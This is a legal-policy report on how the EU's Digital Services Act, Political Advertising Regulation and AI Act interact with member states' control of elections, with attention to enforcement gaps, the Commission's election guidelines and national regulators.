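# Jurisdictional gaps between EU rules on AI and online platforms and nationally run elections

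## Which powers belong to the EU and which to its member states

The 27 member states of the European Union (EU) make some of their laws in common and the rest separately. Elections are mostly a national matter. Each member state calls its own parliamentary, presidential and local votes, decides who may stand, polices the campaign, counts the ballots and settles disputes about the result. But much campaigning now runs through online platforms, paid digital advertising and tools that generate text, images and voices by artificial intelligence (AI), and the EU has written common rules for these. The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces the rules in some cases, and in others the authorities of one member state enforce them on behalf of all the others.

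This is a split competence, meaning that the EU may act on one side of a problem and the member states on the other. Many policies work this way without much trouble, but elections are harder because each takes place in one country on a fixed day and is seldom rerun. A split competence can then create a jurisdictional gap, where a rule applies but no authority can enforce it in the right place and in time. For example, a fake recording of a candidate might spread on a platform two days before a vote. The electoral authority (the national commission, bureau or court that runs the election and applies electoral law) may see the harm at once but have no power over the platform. The European Commission may have power over the platform, but it has none over the election, and its investigations take months.

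### What the treaties give the EU

The Treaty on European Union (TEU) and the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU) contain the EU's constitutional rules. Under the principle of conferral in Article 5 TEU, the EU may act only within the powers that the member states have given it in the treaties. All other powers remain with the states under Article 4(1) TEU. An EU law therefore needs a legal basis, which is a treaty article that authorises it. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, can annul a law that lacks one. No article gives the EU a general power over national elections.

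Article 4(2) TEU also requires the EU to respect its member states' national identities, "inherent in their fundamental structures, political and constitutional", and their essential state functions. It gives territorial integrity, law and order and national security as examples of these functions, and leaves national security to the states alone. Running elections is not among the examples, though few functions seem more essential to a democratic state. Governments readily invoke the article when EU law touches on their political institutions, but it has helped them less in court than its wording might suggest.

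The treaties give the EU a few narrow electoral powers. Under Article 22 TFEU, EU citizens who live in a member state other than their own ("mobile citizens") may vote and stand there in municipal and European Parliament elections under the same conditions as nationals. Two directives, adopted in 1993 and 1994, set practical rules, such as how to register and which documents candidates must provide, but neither harmonises the states' electoral systems. A French citizen living in Warsaw can therefore vote for the city council and for Poland's members of the European Parliament, but EU law gives her no vote for the Polish parliament or president.

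Article 223 TFEU covers only elections to the European Parliament. It provides for a uniform procedure, or at least common principles, but either is very hard to adopt. The Parliament drafts a proposal, the Council (where the national governments sit) must agree unanimously, the Parliament must consent, and every member state must then approve the outcome under its own constitution, so one government can hold up even modest changes. The common rules now in force go back to the Electoral Act of 1976. They require proportional representation, allow states to set a threshold of up to 5% of the vote, bar members from holding certain other offices and set a Thursday-to-Sunday window for voting. According to the European Parliament's guide to electoral procedures, the Council adopted a further reform in 2018, which cannot enter into force until Spain, the last state outstanding, ratifies it.

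### How EU law reaches a campaign

Because the EU has so little power over elections, its rules on campaigning rest mostly on Article 114 TFEU. This article allows the Parliament and the Council to harmonise national laws so that the internal market, the EU's area of free trade in goods and services, works properly.

The Court of Justice showed the article's limits in 2000, when it annulled a directive that banned nearly all tobacco advertising. The Court held that banning advertising on posters and ashtrays and in cinemas did nothing to help trade between member states. But it also accepted that where a law does remove real obstacles to trade, the legislature may give decisive weight to another concern, in that case public health, when deciding what the law contains. The EU regulates online campaigning today on roughly the same legal theory, with elections in place of public health.

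The Digital Services Act (DSA), Regulation (EU) 2022/2065, governs online platforms and search engines and is based on Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. Services that the Commission has designated as very large, which have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, must also assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning society-wide risks such as harm to electoral processes. The Commission supervises these extra duties, while a national authority in each member state, the Digital Services Coordinator, supervises the DSA more generally.

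The Political Advertising Regulation, Regulation (EU) 2024/900, has applied in full since 10 October 2025. It requires those who sell and publish political advertisements to disclose who paid for them, and restricts the use of personal data to target them at particular voters.

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the EU's general law on AI systems and models. It places strict requirements on certain systems meant to influence how people vote. It also requires those who publish deepfakes, which are images, audio or video that would falsely appear authentic, to disclose that AI made or altered them. The Act is based on Article 114 TFEU and, for some rules on biometric systems in policing, on the data protection power in Article 16 TFEU.

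The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/900* (2024) explains how the EU's power over the internal market extends to political campaigns. Advertising is a service because someone normally pays for it, and the treaties protect trade in services. National rules on political advertising differ, and some states forbid firms from other member states to provide political services during an election period. A small agency that wants to work across borders must learn several sets of rules and may decline the work instead. Harmonised rules remove that obstacle. The regulation's limits on targeting rest separately on Article 16 because they restrict the processing of personal data.

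According to the same preamble, the regulation harmonises some subjects more than others. It fully harmonises transparency rules, so member states may be neither stricter nor laxer than the EU. On foreign money it sets only a minimum standard. In the three months before a vote, providers may sell political advertising only to EU citizens, certain permanent residents with a right to vote in that election, and EU-based bodies that no third-country entity controls, but a state may impose a longer or tighter ban. The regulation does not cover the content of advertisements, campaign financing, individual donations or silence periods. An advertisement published on the eve of a vote can therefore be subject to both an EU labelling requirement and a national ban, enforced by different authorities.

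Some dispute that Article 114 reaches this far. Hungary has asked the Court to annul another law based on it, the European Media Freedom Act, which protects media independence. According to the case notice on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, Hungary argues that media services have a cultural and an economic side and that the act does not govern the economic one. Erik Longo's *Grounding Media Freedom in the EU* also discusses the concern that the article lets the EU expand its powers over media policy. The objection is weaker against the Political Advertising Regulation, which covers paid services that firms sell across borders. It would be stronger against an attempt to use Article 114 to regulate what candidates say.

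The Commission can still issue recommendations where it cannot legislate. In December 2023 it issued a non-binding recommendation encouraging parties and campaign organisations to adopt pledges on fair campaigning. In April 2024 all the European political parties, which are EU-wide federations of national parties, signed a non-binding code of conduct for that year's European elections.

### What stays national

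The states keep nearly everything that gives an election its shape:

- the date of the vote and the length of the campaign;
- campaign silence, the period just before a vote in which national law forbids campaigning;
- spending limits and the rules on donations;
- the conditions for standing as a candidate;
- electoral offences and their penalties;
- the power to review a result and, if need be, annul it.

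Campaign rules differ widely between Germany, Spain and Poland. German law sets no fixed campaign period for a federal election, no general day of silence and no cap on party spending, but it forbids canvassing in and immediately around polling stations on election day. Spain fixes the official campaign at fifteen days and ends it at the start of the day before the vote, which is kept as a "day of reflection". In Poland, the campaign opens when the authorities publish the decision calling the election and closes 24 hours before polling day begins. Polish law also caps spending on election advertising and allows only electoral committees, which parties, coalitions or groups of voters set up to nominate candidates, to run a campaign. A post urging people to vote for a party on the Saturday before a Sunday election is therefore allowed in Germany but can lead to a fine in Poland.

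The states also differ on who judges a contested result. In Germany the federal parliament examines complaints about its own election first, and complainants may then go to the Constitutional Court. In Poland the Supreme Court rules on validity. Romania's Constitutional Court cancelled a presidential election in December 2024 between its two rounds. No EU body can rule on the validity of a national election, cancel it or hear an appeal on the result.

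European Parliament elections have common rules, but they vary between member states almost as much as national elections do. The European Parliament lists a voting age of 16 in Austria, Belgium, Germany and Malta, 17 in Greece and 18 elsewhere. The minimum age for candidates is 18 in most states, 23 in Romania and 25 in Italy and Greece. Voting is compulsory in Belgium, Bulgaria, Luxembourg and Greece. France, Poland and Hungary exclude parties that win less than 5% of the vote, while Germany's Constitutional Court struck down a 5% threshold and later a 3% one.

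A platform may therefore have to comply with up to 27 electoral laws for a single service. Electoral authorities also gain new duties under EU law, which may not fit their national mandates. Becker Castellaro, Lleshi and Müller (2025) reviewed the EU's digital laws for the intergovernmental organisation International IDEA in *Navigating the European Union's Digital Regulatory Framework*. They found that electoral authorities are taking on more of these duties, although their legal mandates and capacities vary widely.

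### The judgments against Czechia and Poland

Member states must comply with EU law even when they use powers they have kept. The Court of Justice confirmed this for elections on 19 November 2024 in two linked judgments, C-808/21 against Czechia and C-814/21 against Poland.

Both countries allowed only their own nationals to join a political party. EU citizens living there from other member states could stand in municipal and European elections, as Article 22 TFEU requires, but only without being party members. *Mobile EU citizens' right to join political parties*, a briefing for the European Parliament (Baraník, 2024), traces the dispute to 2014, when the Commission opened infringement proceedings, the procedure by which it can bring a state before the Court for breaking EU law. The Commission filed its actions in 2021.

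The two governments argued, with some merit, that Article 22 does not mention parties, that the rules on parties are part of a state's constitutional structure, and that the treaties give the EU no power over those rules. They also argued that foreigners who join a party gain influence over national elections, from which EU law allows states to exclude them. Poland added that the Commission had produced no data showing that non-members did worse at the polls.

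Article 22 grants mobile citizens a right to stand "under the same conditions" as nationals. In the Polish case, the Court of Justice's *Judgment of the Court (Grand Chamber) of 19 November 2024* (2024) interpreted this as prohibiting any national measure that treats mobile citizens differently and is liable to undermine the effective exercise of that right. Member states have competence over the conditions of party membership, but they must comply with EU law when they exercise it. Poland could not rely on the principle of conferral, because the EU was enforcing a right that the treaty itself confers.

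The Court also did not need polling data, because it could find the disadvantage in the legislation. Party members choose the candidates and rank them on the list. Parties may use donations, bequests and state subsidies, whereas a committee set up by voters may take money only from Polish citizens permanently resident in Poland and from bank loans. Poland had argued that all candidates have equal access to social media, but the judges replied that party committees generally have more to spend on advertising there.

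The Court accepted Poland's argument that the organisation of national political life is part of the national identity protected by Article 4(2) TEU. But Article 4(2) must be read alongside Articles 2 and 10 TEU, which make democracy and equality founding values of the Union, and it cannot release a state from them. Article 22 TFEU does not cover national elections, and a state may still prevent a party's foreign members from helping to choose candidates for those elections. *Citizenship of the Union* (2024), the Court's press summary of the two cases, also states that EU law does not require states to let citizens of other member states vote or stand in national elections.

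The Czech judgment reached the same result. According to *CJEU Case C-808/21*, an entry in the case-law collection of the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency, the judgment also covers "political movements", which Czech law treats alongside parties. Magdaléna Svobodová, a lawyer at Charles University in Prague, sees the ruling as contributing to the "Europeanization" of political rights in Czechia. That seems right for municipal and European elections but is much less clear for national ones.

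The judgments rest on a specific treaty right that has no equivalent in national parliamentary or presidential elections. The duty to respect EU law when using a national power is general (the Court borrowed it from cases on nationality and on judges), so it presumably also binds a state that regulates a national campaign. What it requires there will depend on which EU rule the state's measures conflict with, such as the freedom to provide services, data protection rules or perhaps the DSA. The judgments give no test for such a conflict. Nor do they settle how far an EU law on platforms may interfere in national political life before it breaches Article 4(2). Although Poland lost, the Court accepted that the organisation of national political life is part of national identity, and some future government will cite that finding.

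In December 2023 Hungary created a Sovereignty Protection Office to investigate people and organisations whose foreign-backed activities might influence voters. The Commission sued, and Hungary replied that it alone had competence in the matter. Juliane Kokott, an independent adviser to the Court of Justice, accepted that states are in principle free to protect their elections from improper foreign interference, according to the Court's summary of her opinion, *Advocate General Kokott* (2026). She nonetheless advised the Court to find against Hungary. The office could demand any information it liked, without judicial review, and in her view its powers partly exceeded what the aim required. They restricted trade in services and the movement of capital, and they interfered with free expression and data protection. Hungary had also imposed stricter requirements on online service providers from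 other member states without first informing those states. Her opinion does not bind the Court, but if the Court follows her reasoning, a government that acts against foreign influence online will have to show that its measures are proportionate and, for providers based elsewhere in the EU, that it gave notice.

It is also unclear how the founding values in Article 2 TEU could protect an election. On 21 April 2026 the Court of Justice announced, in *Values of the European Union* (2026), that it had for the first time found a member state in breach of that article, over a Hungarian law that stigmatised LGBTI+ people. The Swedish institute Sieps, in *The Autonomous Role of Article 2 TEU* (2026), interprets the threshold for a breach as structural rules that cause serious and systemic violations of fundamental rights, and notes that the EU must still act within its conferred powers. A rigged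 electoral law might meet that threshold, but a failure to police deepfakes almost certainly would not.

### Five kinds of gap

There are five kinds of jurisdictional gap, and they need different remedies. A single incident can involve several kinds.

In the simplest gap, *no power*, no authority may act. A state might ban campaigning on the eve of the vote but let its electoral commission give orders only to broadcasters and newspapers. If an influencer breaks the ban with an unpaid post, the commission has no power over it, and EU law contains no such ban for another authority to enforce.

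*No authority* means that the law provides for an enforcer but nobody has appointed or equipped one. Poland, for example, elected a president in mid-2025 before giving any body the powers of a Digital Services Coordinator.

In cases of *power elsewhere*, the body with the power to act is in another member state or in Brussels. Companies generally answer to the authorities of their state of establishment, the country where they have their main EU seat, which for many large platforms is Ireland. Dutch voters may therefore see an unlabelled political advertisement whose publisher is supervised by an authority in Dublin.

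Some bodies have the power to act but use it only after the vote. For example, the European Commission opened formal proceedings against TikTok over Romania's presidential election eleven days after the country's Constitutional Court had annulled the election.

The last kind, *competing powers*, arises when two bodies act at cross purposes. Hungary's office investigated with the stated aim of protecting voters while the Commission argued in court that the law that created it was illegal. Neither institution settled the matter. Human Rights Watch's *Hungary's Sovereignty Protection Office Abolished* (2026) reports that Hungary's parliament voted to abolish the office on 30 June 2026, after a change of government.

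## What large platforms must do for elections, and who enforces it

The DSA's election rules govern how the companies behind very large online platforms and search engines design and run their services. The DSA contains no rules for candidates, parties or ballots. Each company must assess whether its service could harm an election, reduce any risk it finds, pay an outside auditor to check what it has done, and answer to the European Commission. The authorities of the country holding the election have almost no formal role in this.

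### From risk assessment to fine

Under Article 34, a company must look for systemic risks at least once a year, and again before it launches a feature likely to have a critical effect on them. These risks include the spread of illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, public health and minors. A separate category covers "actual or foreseeable" negative effects on civic discourse, electoral processes and public security.

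The risk must come from the design or functioning of the service, or from the way people use it. A platform is therefore responsible for what its own systems do with a lie about a candidate, but not for the lie being told. For instance, its recommender system (the software that picks what each user sees next) might show the lie to two million voters. The company has to examine that system along with its content moderation, advertising tools and handling of data. It must also consider manipulation through fake or automated accounts, and differences between regions and languages. Before a Slovak election, for example, it ought to know how many of its moderators read Slovak.

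The DSA does not say how serious a risk must be to count as systemic. In early 2024, AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin-based group that studies automated decision-making, complained that companies had no guidance on what a systemic risk assessment should contain and that the public could not see how companies carried out these assessments.

Article 35 requires the company to reduce the risks it has found through "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures. These may include, where applicable, changing the recommender system, strengthening moderation, adapting the terms of service, or marking deepfakes prominently and giving users a simple tool for flagging them. The company does not have to take every listed measure, so one unmarked video is not in itself a breach. But a company that has identified deepfakes of candidates as a systemic risk would struggle to explain why it leaves them unmarked.

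The assessment can also trigger duties under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law. National data protection authorities coordinate their work in the European Data Protection Board (EDPB). The Board's *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026) state that a company that identifies systemic risks will probably also have to carry out a data protection impact assessment. The Board does not rule out that showing a person particular content through a recommender system could be an automated "decision" under the GDPR, especially if it has serious consequences for that person. Data protection authorities therefore have their own legal interest in how a platform ranks political content.

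Each year an independent auditor, paid by the company, checks whether the company has met its duties. If the auditor's opinion is not positive, it comes with recommendations, and the company has a month to adopt them or justify doing something else. The company must publish its risk assessment, its mitigation measures and the audit within three months of receiving the audit report. This schedule is poorly suited to elections. The first group of very large services finished their first assessments in late summer 2023. The public might have wanted to read them before the European Parliament elections, but most services published them in November 2024, five months after the vote.

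The Commission supervises all of this. It can demand documents and data, interview staff, inspect premises, order temporary measures and accept binding commitments from the company. If it finds a breach, it can fine the company up to 6% of its annual worldwide turnover.

Germany's federal election of February 2025 is one example of how the Commission uses these powers during a campaign. Elon Musk, the owner of X, had backed the far-right party AfD, and there were claims that X might change its algorithm to favour the party. According to Democracy Reporting International, a Berlin organisation that monitors elections online, the Commission opened no new case about the election and instead widened an existing investigation of X. On 17 January, five weeks before the vote, it requested internal documents on the recommender system and any recent changes to it. It also sought access to X's programming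 interface and ordered the company to preserve documents on future changes to its algorithms until the end of the year, but such steps only secure evidence and do not change what voters see.

### The 2024 election guidelines

Article 35 requires companies' measures to be effective but does not specify which measures to take. The DSA therefore allows the European Commission to issue guidelines on particular risks. The Commission chose elections for the first set, according to its consultation page, *Guidelines for Providers of Very Large Online Platforms* (2024). The consultation ran from 8 February to 7 March 2024 and drew 77 replies. The final text appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 26 April, six weeks before the European elections.

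The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines for providers of Very Large Online Platforms* (2024) apply to national and European elections, and to regional and local votes or referendums where a company finds a risk. The Commission recommends that companies have their election measures working one to six months before an electoral period and keep them in place for at least a month after the vote. For each election, a company should consider a dedicated team with people who know the country, its language and its electoral rules, including when campaign silence begins. It should point users to official information on how and where to vote. The Commission also recommends that companies give influencers a way to declare paid political content, stop disinformation from earning advertising revenue, and make fact-checked falsehoods less prominent in recommendations.

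The Commission distinguishes generative AI services that people can use to make misleading content from services they can use to spread it. For services that make content, it recommends watermarks, metadata or similar techniques that make AI content detectable. It also recommends that companies test a system on election questions before release, with staff and outside experts trying to make it fail, and warn users that answers may be wrong. Answers about an election should draw as far as possible on reliable sources such as electoral authorities.

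Services on which such content spreads should label deepfakes clearly, test whether users notice the labels, and keep the labels in place when users share the content. Their moderation systems should look for the watermarks that AI companies insert. The Commission also recommends that platforms adopt rules that sharply cut the reach of AI content containing false claims about the electoral process, such as invented irregularities. When this content is lawful, the company must weigh the effect of its policies on free expression, "including political expression, parody and satire".

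The guidelines are not binding. The Commission calls its recommendations "best practices at this moment in time", and much of the wording is soft, with phrases such as "should consider" and "to the extent technically feasible". But the duty in Article 35 is binding, and the Commission judges whether a company has met it. When it announced the guidelines, in a statement reproduced by the European Audiovisual Observatory, the Commission said that a service that departs from them must prove that its own measures are equally effective. A company that follows the guidelines can therefore answer the Commission's questions more easily and with less risk of an investigation.

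Compliance does not fully protect a company from enforcement either. The European Commission offers voluntary reviews of companies' election measures, but stresses that these are not full compliance assessments and do not limit its enforcement powers. It also reserves the right to change its interpretation of Article 35 as it gains experience.

A comment on Verfassungsblog (2024), a forum for constitutional lawyers, described the guidelines' effect while they were still a draft. The Commission "strongly encourages" companies to follow them, and backs this with powers that it had already begun to use against X. Any company that wants to avoid the cost and embarrassment of proceedings has good reason to adopt the main measures. Commission officials were fairly open about this, and one told the technology news site The Stack that "election integrity is a key priority for DSA enforcement".

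### Peukert's objections and the Commission's case

Alexander Peukert, a professor of information law at Goethe University Frankfurt, made the most thorough legal criticism in *Response to the Public Consultation* (2024). He began by arguing that Article 35 covers less than the Commission assumed. On his reading, a risk is systemic only if it threatens an electoral process as a whole, so a false post, or a foreign campaign that never goes viral, does not qualify. He cited the Commission's report on the 2019 European elections, which had identified no large-scale covert interference, and a body of research that finds online disinformation to be limited in scale and impact.

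Peukert wanted companies to escalate their response only as the danger grew. They would always look for risks and provide transparency, for example through labels. Once they had found a campaign that could plausibly damage a whole election, they could add notes and prompts, then take stronger steps such as cutting off advertising revenue, with removal coming last.

Peukert also found the draft's terms too vague, because it defined neither disinformation nor "foreign information manipulation and interference", the EU's term for influence operations run from abroad. The EU's diplomatic service describes such interference as a "mostly non-illegal" pattern of behaviour. The Commission was therefore encouraging companies to act against largely lawful speech, and Peukert thinks its authority to do so is highly questionable. Because local, regional and national elections follow one another almost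 without a break, he also expected that measures meant for campaigns would become permanent and spread to political opinion in general.

Peukert also objects to the Commission's recommendation that companies exchange information with national authorities before and during elections. He argues that if an interior ministry points out a lawful post to a platform and the platform hides it, the state may be responsible for restricting free expression without any law that allows it, since the DSA's provision on national orders covers only illegal content. He adds that these informal contacts conflict with Article 56(2) of the DSA, which gives the Commission alone the power to supervise and enforce the risk duties.

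The other concerns AI. The DSA's special duties apply to online platforms and search engines. Peukert argues that a platform stores and spreads what its users post, while a chatbot that writes new text does neither, so the Commission had no basis in Article 35 for recommendations on how companies create AI content. His example is My AI, the chatbot inside Snapchat, and he would leave such systems to the AI Act.

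The Commission accepted little of this. Its final text still does not define disinformation, and it still addresses both the creation and the spread of AI content. But it limits the purpose of contacts with national authorities to sharing information that helps either side do its job, and it recommends that both report publicly on these exchanges.

The DSA's text supports the Commission's position. Lawmakers listed electoral processes as a separate risk from illegal content, and the separate entry would have little point if it covered only illegal speech. Peukert concedes that the electoral category is about content that is lawful in itself. There is also a practical justification for much of what the Commission recommends on staffing, testing and preparation. Nobody knows in advance which campaign will go viral, and a company that hires its Romanian-speaking analysts after one has done so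 will be too late.

It is a weaker justification for recommendations about particular kinds of lawful content, and the final wording gives Peukert's worry some basis. The Commission tells companies to assess the effect on fundamental rights when they decide what to remove, so it clearly expects them to remove some "legal but harmful" AI content. Peukert's point about Article 56(2) is even harder to answer, and it came up again a year later when the national coordinators described how they saw their own role.

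### The draft revision of November 2026

On 10 November 2026 the Commission published a revised draft. Its press release, *Commission invites views on draft revised election guidelines under Digital Services Act*, cited the rapid development of generative AI and more sophisticated manipulation as reasons. The European Council of heads of state and government had also called for a revision, and French President Emmanuel Macron had demanded stricter controls on algorithms and a larger role for member states, according to Tar and Bertuzzi (2026), in *Macron calls for urgent update of EU digital rules guidance*.

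The European Commission's *Targeted consultation on the draft revised election guidelines* describes five main changes, some of which go well beyond the 2024 text while others barely do.

| Subject | Guidelines of 2024 | Draft of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinated manipulation | Rules against fake accounts and botnets; detection and disruption where the company identifies a risk | Early detection of coordinated fake behaviour, and dismantling of the networks behind it |
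| Recommender systems | Regular assessment; tests with outside experts; less prominence for disinformation | Assessment of suspicious trends before they go viral; a test for manipulation before every national election; a record of all changes in the six months before a vote |
| AI content | Clear labels on deepfakes, which remain when users share them | The same labels, plus fast removal of illegal deepfakes of candidates |
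| Candidates | Rules against impersonation; attention to illegal threats and harassment | Dedicated channels to the platforms and swift handling of threats, harassment and impersonation, on neutral terms for all candidates |
| Reporting | An internal review after the vote and a public version, without a deadline | A report to the Commission and national authorities within 30 days, and a public version |

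The record of changes to recommender systems may matter most. In the German case, the Commission had to order X to preserve its documents. The order came five weeks before the vote and covered only later changes. If companies kept such a record routinely, an investigator could check afterwards whether a platform had changed its ranking during the campaign, and in whose favour.

The reporting deadline would give national authorities information they now have no regular access to, but the information may arrive too late to help in a dispute over the result. In Poland, for example, voters have 14 days after the result is announced to contest a presidential election.

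Whether a deepfake of a candidate is "illegal" depends largely on national law. A fabricated video of a party leader may be defamatory, breach an electoral code or count as satire, depending on the country, so the same recommendation could lead a platform to remove a clip in one state and leave it up in another.

The European Commission says the revised guidelines are "content-neutral" and do not ask platforms to delete lawful content. This answers part of Peukert's criticism, since a company can test algorithms and break up networks of fake accounts without judging whether a post is true. But a platform can also restrict speech by leaving a post online and showing it to almost nobody, which the 2024 guidelines recommend for content that fact-checkers have found to be false. A fully neutral text would have to drop or narrow that recommendation.

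The consultation closed on 23 November after less than two weeks. Four days earlier, the European Board for Digital Services (2026), which is made up of the national coordinators and chaired by the Commission, announced that it expected the Commission to adopt the new guidelines before the end of the year. That leaves the Commission little time to act on the responses. The 2024 guidelines remain in place until it adopts the new ones.

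### What the coordinator in the voting state can do

Under the DSA's general rule, only the member state where a company is established supervises it, wherever its users live. *Case C-841/25* (2026), the notice in the Official Journal of the European Union of an action against Spain, sets out two exceptions for very large services. Only the Commission may enforce their special duties, including those in Articles 34 and 35. It may also enforce their other duties under the DSA, such as handling users' complaints, and once it has opened proceedings over an infringement, the state of establishment can no longer pursue the same one.

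Suppose the Slovak coordinator notices, ten days before an election, that hundreds of new accounts on a platform based in Dublin are promoting one candidate. It cannot order the platform to look into this or to change its recommendations. Nor can its Irish counterpart, because only the Commission enforces the risk duties. The Slovak coordinator can call the platform and send the Commission its evidence with a reasoned request to assess the matter, but the Commission decides whether and when to act. This is a case of what the previous section called power elsewhere, and during a campaign it can easily become late power too.

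The coordinators accept that enforcing the election duties is "the exclusive competence of the Commission", in the words of the European Board for Digital Services' *DSA Elections Toolkit for Digital Services Coordinators* (2025). The Slovak regulator drew up the toolkit with colleagues from Italy, France, Germany, Ireland and Estonia. The coordinators' role is to share information, build up knowledge and help others cooperate.

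The many remaining activities are optional. Before the vote, a coordinator can find out which national bodies have powers over online content and which can issue orders to platforms. It can explain the electoral calendar to the companies and bring them together with the electoral authority, the police, parties and researchers at a round table. It can also publish guidance for candidates on reporting illegal content, encourage researchers to use their right of access to platform data, set up emergency contact lists and rehearse for a crisis. After the vote, it can report on what happened. For a snap election, the Board advises coordinators to concentrate on contacts and emergency channels, since there will be no time for the rest.

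A platform's staff in Dublin may not know that a country's campaign silence begins on Friday at midnight, and a regulator who tells them can prevent a lot of trouble. But the arrangement depends on companies' goodwill. If a company does not come to the round table, or comes and does nothing, the coordinator can only inform the Commission.

The toolkit also leaves Peukert's question open. The law firm White & Case, in *European Commission publishes 'DSA elections toolkit'*, sees a tension between the coordinators' wish to help supervise election measures, which the Commission seems to share, and a law that reserves the relevant powers to the Commission. It reads the toolkit as an attempt to ease that tension and expects coordinators to become more interventionist. The Board and the Commission drew up the toolkit together, yet it carries a notice that it does not represent the Commission's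 official position. Its case studies and specific examples are for internal use only, which makes it harder for outsiders to check any suspicion that regulators pressure platforms informally. The public can read what coordinators might do in an election, but has to rely on their later reports to learn what they did.

A DSA incident protocol might clarify who does what in an emergency. The Commission was preparing one in November 2025, according to *Overview of the Latest Developments Under the Digital Services Act*, a survey in the European criminal law journal eucrim. A year later, the European Board for Digital Services was still discussing its development.

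### States that did not empower their coordinator

Coordinators can play even the modest role described in the toolkit only if they exist and have legal powers. The DSA required every member state to appoint one by 17 February 2024, give it powers of investigation and enforcement, and set penalties. Several missed the deadline. Peukert noted that Germany was among them while the Commission was consulting on its election guidelines, and argued that the Commission could not lawfully issue the guidelines without first hearing from every member state's coordinator.

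In May 2025 the Commission announced that it would take Czechia, Cyprus, Poland, Portugal and Spain to the Court of Justice. Poland had not formally appointed a coordinator. The other four had named one without giving it the necessary powers, and none of the five had set the penalties.

The Spanish case shows how slowly this remedy works. According to a notice in the Official Journal of the European Union, the Commission sent Spain a letter of formal notice in July 2024 and a reasoned opinion, the last warning before court, that December. It sued on 17 December 2025. Spain does not dispute that it has failed to take the necessary measures. The Court had not ruled when the notice was published in February 2026, and the Commission was asking it only to declare that Spain had breached the DSA and to order Spain to pay costs. A fine would normally require a second case, if Spain did not comply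 with the first judgment.

A coordinator without powers affects elections mainly through the smaller platforms based in its state, which nobody can then investigate or fine under the DSA. These platforms matter in a campaign because people banned from a large platform can move to a small one. The Commission's supervision of very large platforms is unaffected, because coordinators have no share in it. A coordinator without powers will probably also have less influence when it invites companies to talk.

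Changing the division of powers would require new legislation. On 4 December 2026 the Commission opened a call for evidence for its evaluation of the DSA, which it aims to finish by November 2027. The European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on Digital Services Act* lists the subjects it will examine, including the range of services the DSA covers, its fit with other laws and the handling of complaints. Chatbots could come up in the review of which services are covered. The list does not include the enforcement of Articles 34 and 35.

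## Political advertising rules and the national authorities that apply them

A separate law, the Political Advertising Regulation, covers paid political messages. National authorities enforce almost all of it, even when an advertisement runs on a service that the Commission supervises under the DSA. Lawmakers wanted voters to see who pays for the messages that reach them. However, Google and Meta stopped accepting political advertisements in the EU just before the Regulation took full effect, and outsiders lost access to much of the information they once had about such advertising.

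### One advertisement, step by step

Suppose a candidate for the Dutch parliament buys a video ad about rents three weeks before the vote, on a platform that still sells political advertising and has its main EU office in Dublin.

The European Union's Regulation treats any message by, for or on behalf of a "political actor" as political unless it is purely private or purely commercial. Political actors include parties, candidates, elected officials, members of governments and campaign organisations. The video about rents is therefore political because a candidate is behind it, even if it never mentions the election. An advertisement for bread from a bakery she owned would normally fall outside the definition because it is purely commercial.

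The same video would be harder to classify if a tenants' union had bought it. A message from anyone who is not a political actor counts as political advertising only if it is "liable and designed" to influence a vote, voting behaviour or the making of a law. Bressanelli and Bernardi (2026) explain in *Challenges of implementation of the regulation on political advertising*, a briefing for the European Parliament, that the Commission's guidelines of October 2025 require both conditions to be met. The publisher has to look at the content, sponsor, timing, audience and aim, and cannot infer from a message's effect that it was designed to have that effect. A union video urging people to support a rent bill now before parliament would probably meet the test, while one explaining how to challenge a rent increase probably would not.

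Newspaper editorials and opinions people express in a personal capacity are not political advertising unless someone else pays for them. The transparency rules also do not apply if a candidate posts a video on her own account, because the platform takes no money for spreading it.

Before selling advertising space to a candidate, the platform must ask her to declare whether the advertisement is political and whether she may sponsor it. She is responsible for the truth of her answer. The platform has to ask for a correction only if the declaration is manifestly wrong, meaning the error is apparent from the advertisement, the sponsor or the context without further checking. The limit on foreign sponsors in the three months before a vote depends on the same declaration. A foreign-controlled company that declares itself Dutch-owned breaks the law, but the platform may have no reason to notice.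 If a government calls a snap election, the limit applies only from the announcement.

The platform then labels the video as a political advertisement. The label names the sponsor and anyone who controls the sponsor, states which election the advertisement concerns and discloses any targeting. It also leads to a transparency notice that states what the candidate paid for this advertisement and for the whole campaign, whether the money was public or private, whether it came from inside or outside the EU, how long the advertisement will run and, where technically feasible, how many people have viewed it. The label must stay on when other users share the video. If the platform cannot quickly complete missing information, it must stop showing the advertisement. The platform keeps the notice for seven years.

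Next, the candidate wants to reach renters under 35. The platform may use personal data for this only if it collected the data from the people concerned and they explicitly consented to its use for political advertising, not just advertising in general. Profiling with sensitive data, such as political opinions, religion or health, is forbidden altogether. People who refuse consent must be able to use the service without political advertising. The platform also may not target anyone it knows to be at least a year below the voting age, so the cut-off in European elections is two years lower in Austria than in Poland.

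The same limits cover ad delivery, the automated process that selects which members of a chosen audience see an advertisement. Large platforms sell most of their advertising this way. Without consent, the platform would have to place the video by other means, for example next to articles about housing.

Some deadlines shorten in the last month before the vote. A platform must then deal with a user's report of a missing label within 48 hours, and it must give a national authority any records it requests within 48 hours instead of the usual eight working days. Smaller companies have more leeway. Journalists, researchers, election observers and rival parties may also request the records, but the platform still has up to a month to respond. A reporter who asks about the rent video on the day it appears could lawfully receive the answer after the election.

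### What the label does not settle

An advertisement can meet all these requirements and still break the national campaign rules that the Regulation leaves in place. In Ireland, the Broadcasting Act 2009 forbids advertising directed towards a "political end" on television and radio. An Irish candidate could therefore run a properly labelled advertisement on a billboard or website, but not on television or radio.

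The Regulation may help the national bodies that check spending limits. Alongside their annual management report, larger publishers must report what they earned from each political campaign. They must also give these figures to the authorities that audit parties and candidates. But the figures are annual, so they are more useful for auditing accounts than for stopping a candidate from overspending before the vote.

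If the video contains a false statement about a rival, the label shows voters only who paid for it, and the rival has to go to a national court under the defamation or election law that applies there.

### Ireland's three authorities

The Regulation divides enforcement within each member state. The data protection authority supervises targeting and ad delivery. The state must also designate an authority for online platforms and other intermediaries, and one or more for everyone else, such as newspapers and advertising agencies. One of these bodies serves as the national contact point for the other states.

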